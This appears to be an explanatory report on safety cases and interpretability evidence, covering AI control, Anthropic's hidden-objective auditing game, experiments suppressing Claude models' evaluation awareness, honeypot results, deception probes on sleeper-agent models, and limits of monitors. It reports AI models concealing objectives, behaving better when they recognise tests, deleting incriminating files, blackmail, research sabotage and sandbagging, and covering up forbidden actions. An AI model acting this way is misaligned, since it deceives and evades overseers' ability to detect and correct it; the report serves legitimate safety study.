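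The first two sub-claims provide the protection against attackers. They require understanding only the model's training data and a piece of ordinary software, not the model's neurons. They also hold if customers start to write in new ways, whereas the third has to be checked again whenever the mix of conversations or files changes.

None of the sub-claims is that the model has no hidden objective. A model that tried to reveal a chosen customer's address would fail, because it would have no way to get the address. Seth and Sankarapu discuss this approach, called AI control, which means designing safeguards that work whether or not the model is misaligned. A hidden objective could still affect the third sub-claim, since a model might ignore the staff notes during testing and repeat them later. The company should therefore keep running the checking program on real conversations after release.

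The weakest part of the case is its assumption that there are only three sources. If the company adds a memory that carries text from one customer's conversation into another's, that memory will be a fourth source, which none of the evidence in the table covers. The first sub-claim also fails if the company buys its model from a supplier and can't search the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update such models without notice, so the company might not be running the model it tested.

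Such a short list is plausible because the billing assistant can reach very little. A developer can't list every way an agent with access to email, code and the internet might cause harm. If the developer also can't contain the agent, the safety case will have to include the claim that the agent has no hidden objective, which is the hardest of the five claims to support.

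## How do AI developers use evidence from inside their models?

Before relying on a method to show that an agent has no hidden objective, a developer needs to know whether the method would find one if it were there. Because few models are confirmed to have developed hidden objectives on their own, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted one in one of its models and asked teams of researchers to look for it.

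### The auditing experiment

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built the objective around reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

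Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The three successful teams provoked odd behaviour, searched the training data and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. All three had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed. The training data also made the objective unusually easy to trace, because it included documents describing the biases the model exploited. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in any training document.

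Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05, and that rate would apply only to this planted objective. The experiment is still a good reason to give auditors more access to a model than a chat window provides, but it doesn't show how reassured they should be when they search a new model and find nothing.

### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

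A model with no hidden objective may still behave better when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind can't show how much better. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on that model's abilities and risks, describes an attempt to measure the effect from inside the network:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that seem to represent being tested. For example, record the activations after a sentence stating that the assistant is undergoing testing, record them again after a sentence stating that it is having a conversation, and subtract.
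2. Run the safety tests again while pushing the activations the opposite way.
3. Count how often the model mentions a test, and how often it misbehaves.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen features, to see whether any push of that size has the same effect.

The researchers used 14 directions, four from pairs of sentences and ten from features of a sparse autoencoder. One of these features responded to fake or suspicious content, and during training it had become much more active on tests of this kind.

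The main test consisted of 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the assistant can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance period when nothing records its actions.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, no change to activations | Misbehaviour, test recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
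| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not stated |

Pushing along ten random features produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so the increase wasn't just the result of disturbing the network. But 8–9% is the highest of 14 results and probably overstates the typical effect, since most directions gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing.

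Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this needn't involve scheming, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The model still behaved at least as well as its predecessor with this recognition suppressed, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, was more cautious. According to Fortune (2025), it could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the low deception rates it measured.

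This causal experiment lets developers estimate how the model might behave if it didn't recognise the test, which they can't do from a pass rate. The first of three limits on this estimate is that a direction may not mean what its label suggests. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions also contained something about ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would make the model behave worse for a reason other than failing to recognise the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) supports this concern. It reports that steering a small open model with features related to scheming made the model show more awareness of being tested, but features related to flattery had about the same effect.

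Another limit, Anthropic suggests, is that altering the model may have damaged its reasoning somewhat. In one honeypot, the altered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for Claude models that misbehave without being altered.

Finally, an intervention shows how a direction can affect behaviour, but not how much it does so in ordinary operation. To check this, the researchers collected ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often, without intervening. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation between answers must have had other causes.

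### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic left honeypot-like scenarios out of training for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, because it suspected that they had taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests. It then repeated the experiment and found weaker effects, according to the new model's system card. Suppressing test recognition modestly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, but random features had a similar but smaller effect. Rates of research sabotage did not change, and blackmail rose slightly. Some of the directions improved the model's behaviour on a test of flattery and another of deceiving users.

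Anthropic infers that test awareness matters less for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5. That is plausible, but the intervention's weak effect could also mean that it failed to remove the awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that outputs a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Stating in the prompt that this was not a test almost eliminated the marker, and steering the model's activations worked less well. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the next model, *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that steering reduced how often the model mentioned a test but had little effect on awareness it didn't mention.

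The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap between how often a model mentions being tested and how well it can detect tests. When answering without reasoning first, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of scenarios, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers asked directly, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use.

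Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6 made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic considered two explanations. The model might be easier to misuse in practice than the tests suggest, or considering whether it is being tested might be part of how it detects misuse, so that suppressing this removes a defence it would also have with real users. Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same directions are active when the model refuses real attempts at misuse. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic found the same pattern in Claude Mythos.

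By June 2026, Anthropic had stated in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The headline figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is instead the share of simulated conversations in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that both conditions were met. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

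cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission. If 43% of test conversations contain a choice that test awareness shaped, readers need to know what the model would have chosen otherwise. The scoring also relies on reading the model's activations, whereas the smaller and cruder Sonnet 4.5 experiment tested directly what the awareness caused.

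Some evaluators already can't use their own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows where such evidence fits in a developer's argument. One of its main claims is that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds: experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It judges that each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The first two extrapolate from other models, so they raise the same questions as applying a finding about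 rats to people. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

### Deception probes

A developer can also train a probe to detect deception in a model's activations. To test such a probe, researchers need examples of deception, which they have mostly had to create themselves.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a signal. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The probe's training examples were unrelated to code and included a question asking whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe still separated the prompts that would trigger misbehaviour from the rest almost perfectly. The researchers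 warned that this might not work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it, because deliberately training the behaviour in may have made it unusually easy to detect.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried more realistic cases with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on simple examples, such as the model following instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on scenarios in which the model concealed an illegal share trade or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary, unrelated chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

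Both figures depend on these conditions. The 1% figure comes from ordinary chats, and a probe may raise more false alarms where honest replies resemble deceptive ones, as Gupta and colleagues found with sarcasm. Anthropic had a similar problem when it monitored features of Opus 4.5 during training. A feature labelled "fraud/deception" became active during role-play, although one labelled "holding back true thoughts" became active when the model deceived by omission.

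### What a silent probe tells us

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of deceptive replies, and a false-positive rate of 1%. If it stays silent on a reply, we should multiply the odds that the reply is deceptive by

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.05

That is strong evidence of honesty. But now suppose that the 95% holds only for planted deception, and that the probe catches just half of the deception that arises naturally. The factor is then 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5, and the same silence only halves the odds. If we began by giving a reply a 10% chance of being deceptive, the results are:

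| Sensitivity | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance of deception after silence | A flag multiplies the odds by | Chance of deception after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 95 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% | 50 | 85% |

If the false-positive rate holds, a flag is about equally strong evidence in either case, but the evidential value of the absence of a flag changes tenfold. A probe of uncertain sensitivity is therefore much better at raising suspicion than at removing it, and a safety claim requires removing it.

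We can't tell from the probe's readings which row of the table applies. The 95% is a frequency measured on deception that researchers produced. To use it for a new model, we have to assume that natural deception belongs to the same reference class. The claim "this model is honest, because the probe didn't flag deception" is therefore a statistical generalisation, even though every measurement came from inside the network.

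Testing the probe on another thousand planted cases would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it would not support the assumption that the probe detects natural cases equally well. Testing it on just five natural cases would provide better evidence. If its true sensitivity to natural cases were 50%, it would catch all five only about 3% of the time. But someone would have to find those cases without using the probe, because it would be certain to catch any case it had been used to find.

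A hundred probe readings that show no deception may be little better evidence than one, because a probe that misses a model's deception once will probably miss it every time.

Knowing how a model deceives could give developers more reason to expect a probe to catch new kinds of deception. If researchers showed that the model can't deceive anyone without using the activations the probe reads, then a new kind of deception would have to use them too. To show this, they would need to disable those activations and find that deception fails in many settings, including ones unlike the probe's training examples. Even a high detection rate on planted cases doesn't show that deception depends on those activations.

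### Should safety depend on understanding?

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, who later worked on the auditing experiment, argues that safety evaluations should require more than behavioural tests. He says that checking a model for deception may mean competing with a highly capable adversary that is trying to escape detection, and that preventing deception during training may be easier. But if regulators accept behavioural tests as the standard of safety, developers will have little reason to do this preventive work. Hubinger would keep the tests but also evaluate whether developers understand what kind of model they have produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He doesn't insist that this understanding come from mechanistic interpretability.

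Hubinger concedes that nobody knows how a developer could prove such understanding. He considers several candidate tests and finds a problem with each:

- *Checking an explanation against the network.* An explanation can pass by stating that every part of the model matters for everything it does, which is true but useless.
- *Auditing games*, such as the one Anthropic later ran. They measure how good the investigators' tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model.
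- *Predicting how the model will behave in new situations.* A developer could do this by training a similar model and watching it. And success on situations that can be tested may not carry over to the one that matters, a model that turns on its overseers when it can get away with it.

In a later comment, he adds that a standard must address the worst case. If developers' understanding of a model held only on average over a narrow set of inputs, they would still have the problem they had with behavioural tests.

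Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic about the tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, and called it basically unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how such systems work. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He cited the auditing experiment as encouraging practice. Hubinger's objection to auditing games applies here, since finding one planted flaw shows that the tools can work but not that they would find most flaws.

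In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Compression would also lose the rare, irregular cases, where many of the dangers are. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. They also point to disappointing results. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months analysing one task in a model called Chinchilla, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind gave them lower priority.

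Hendrycks and Hiscott would study patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and use them to adjust a model's behaviour. They argue that Amodei's comparison to a brain scan supports their approach, because a scan shows which areas are active but doesn't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, published four months later, partly supports each side. It weakens the charge that interpretability has produced almost no useful results, since it revealed a weakness in safety tests that the tests themselves could not have measured. But the researchers didn't trace a circuit, and four of their directions came from contrasting pairs of sentences, the sort of method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases applies equally to that method. A direction that represents honesty in a few hundred sample prompts may represent something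 else in an unusual one, and only further samples or a deeper explanation would reveal the difference.

Their argument about compression is strongest against the hope of explaining a whole model to a person. It is weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, or against ARC's plan for explanations that only a program needs to follow.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a middle position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that current tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't be confident that there is none. This contradicts Amodei's hope for reliable detection. But Nanda thinks behavioural methods won't be reliable either, and he wants developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of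 defence. His position suggests, in response to Hubinger, that nobody may be able to meet a standard based on full understanding and, in response to Hendrycks and Hiscott, that a tool can be useful without explaining everything.

Combining safety checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If tests miss half of all deceptive models and a probe independently misses half, together they miss a quarter, but if both miss the same models, adding the probe catches no more of them. Probes and tests probably fail in somewhat different ways, because a model can improve its answers without changing what a probe reads, but nobody has measured how often both miss the same models when the deception arose naturally.

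Nanda's team has since acted on this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that influenced him. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

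### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

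Developers use evidence from inside their models partly because what models write is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Claude and other systems have also caused real incidents, including attacks on actual computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its outputs may not show this.

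Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's target date of 2027 has not yet passed, but a developer that shared the team's view could not use such a monitor's failure to find a hidden objective as its main evidence that the model has none.

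The shift towards investigating incidents resembles an idea Hubinger raised in the discussion of his 2023 proposal. He suggested that, if AI develops slowly enough, a standard could require developers to explain every failure after it happens, because an understanding good enough to explain all past failures might be good enough to prevent a catastrophic one. He noted that this stops working once a single failure could be irreparable. Until then, each investigation can also give probe designers a confirmed case of misbehaviour that nobody planted.
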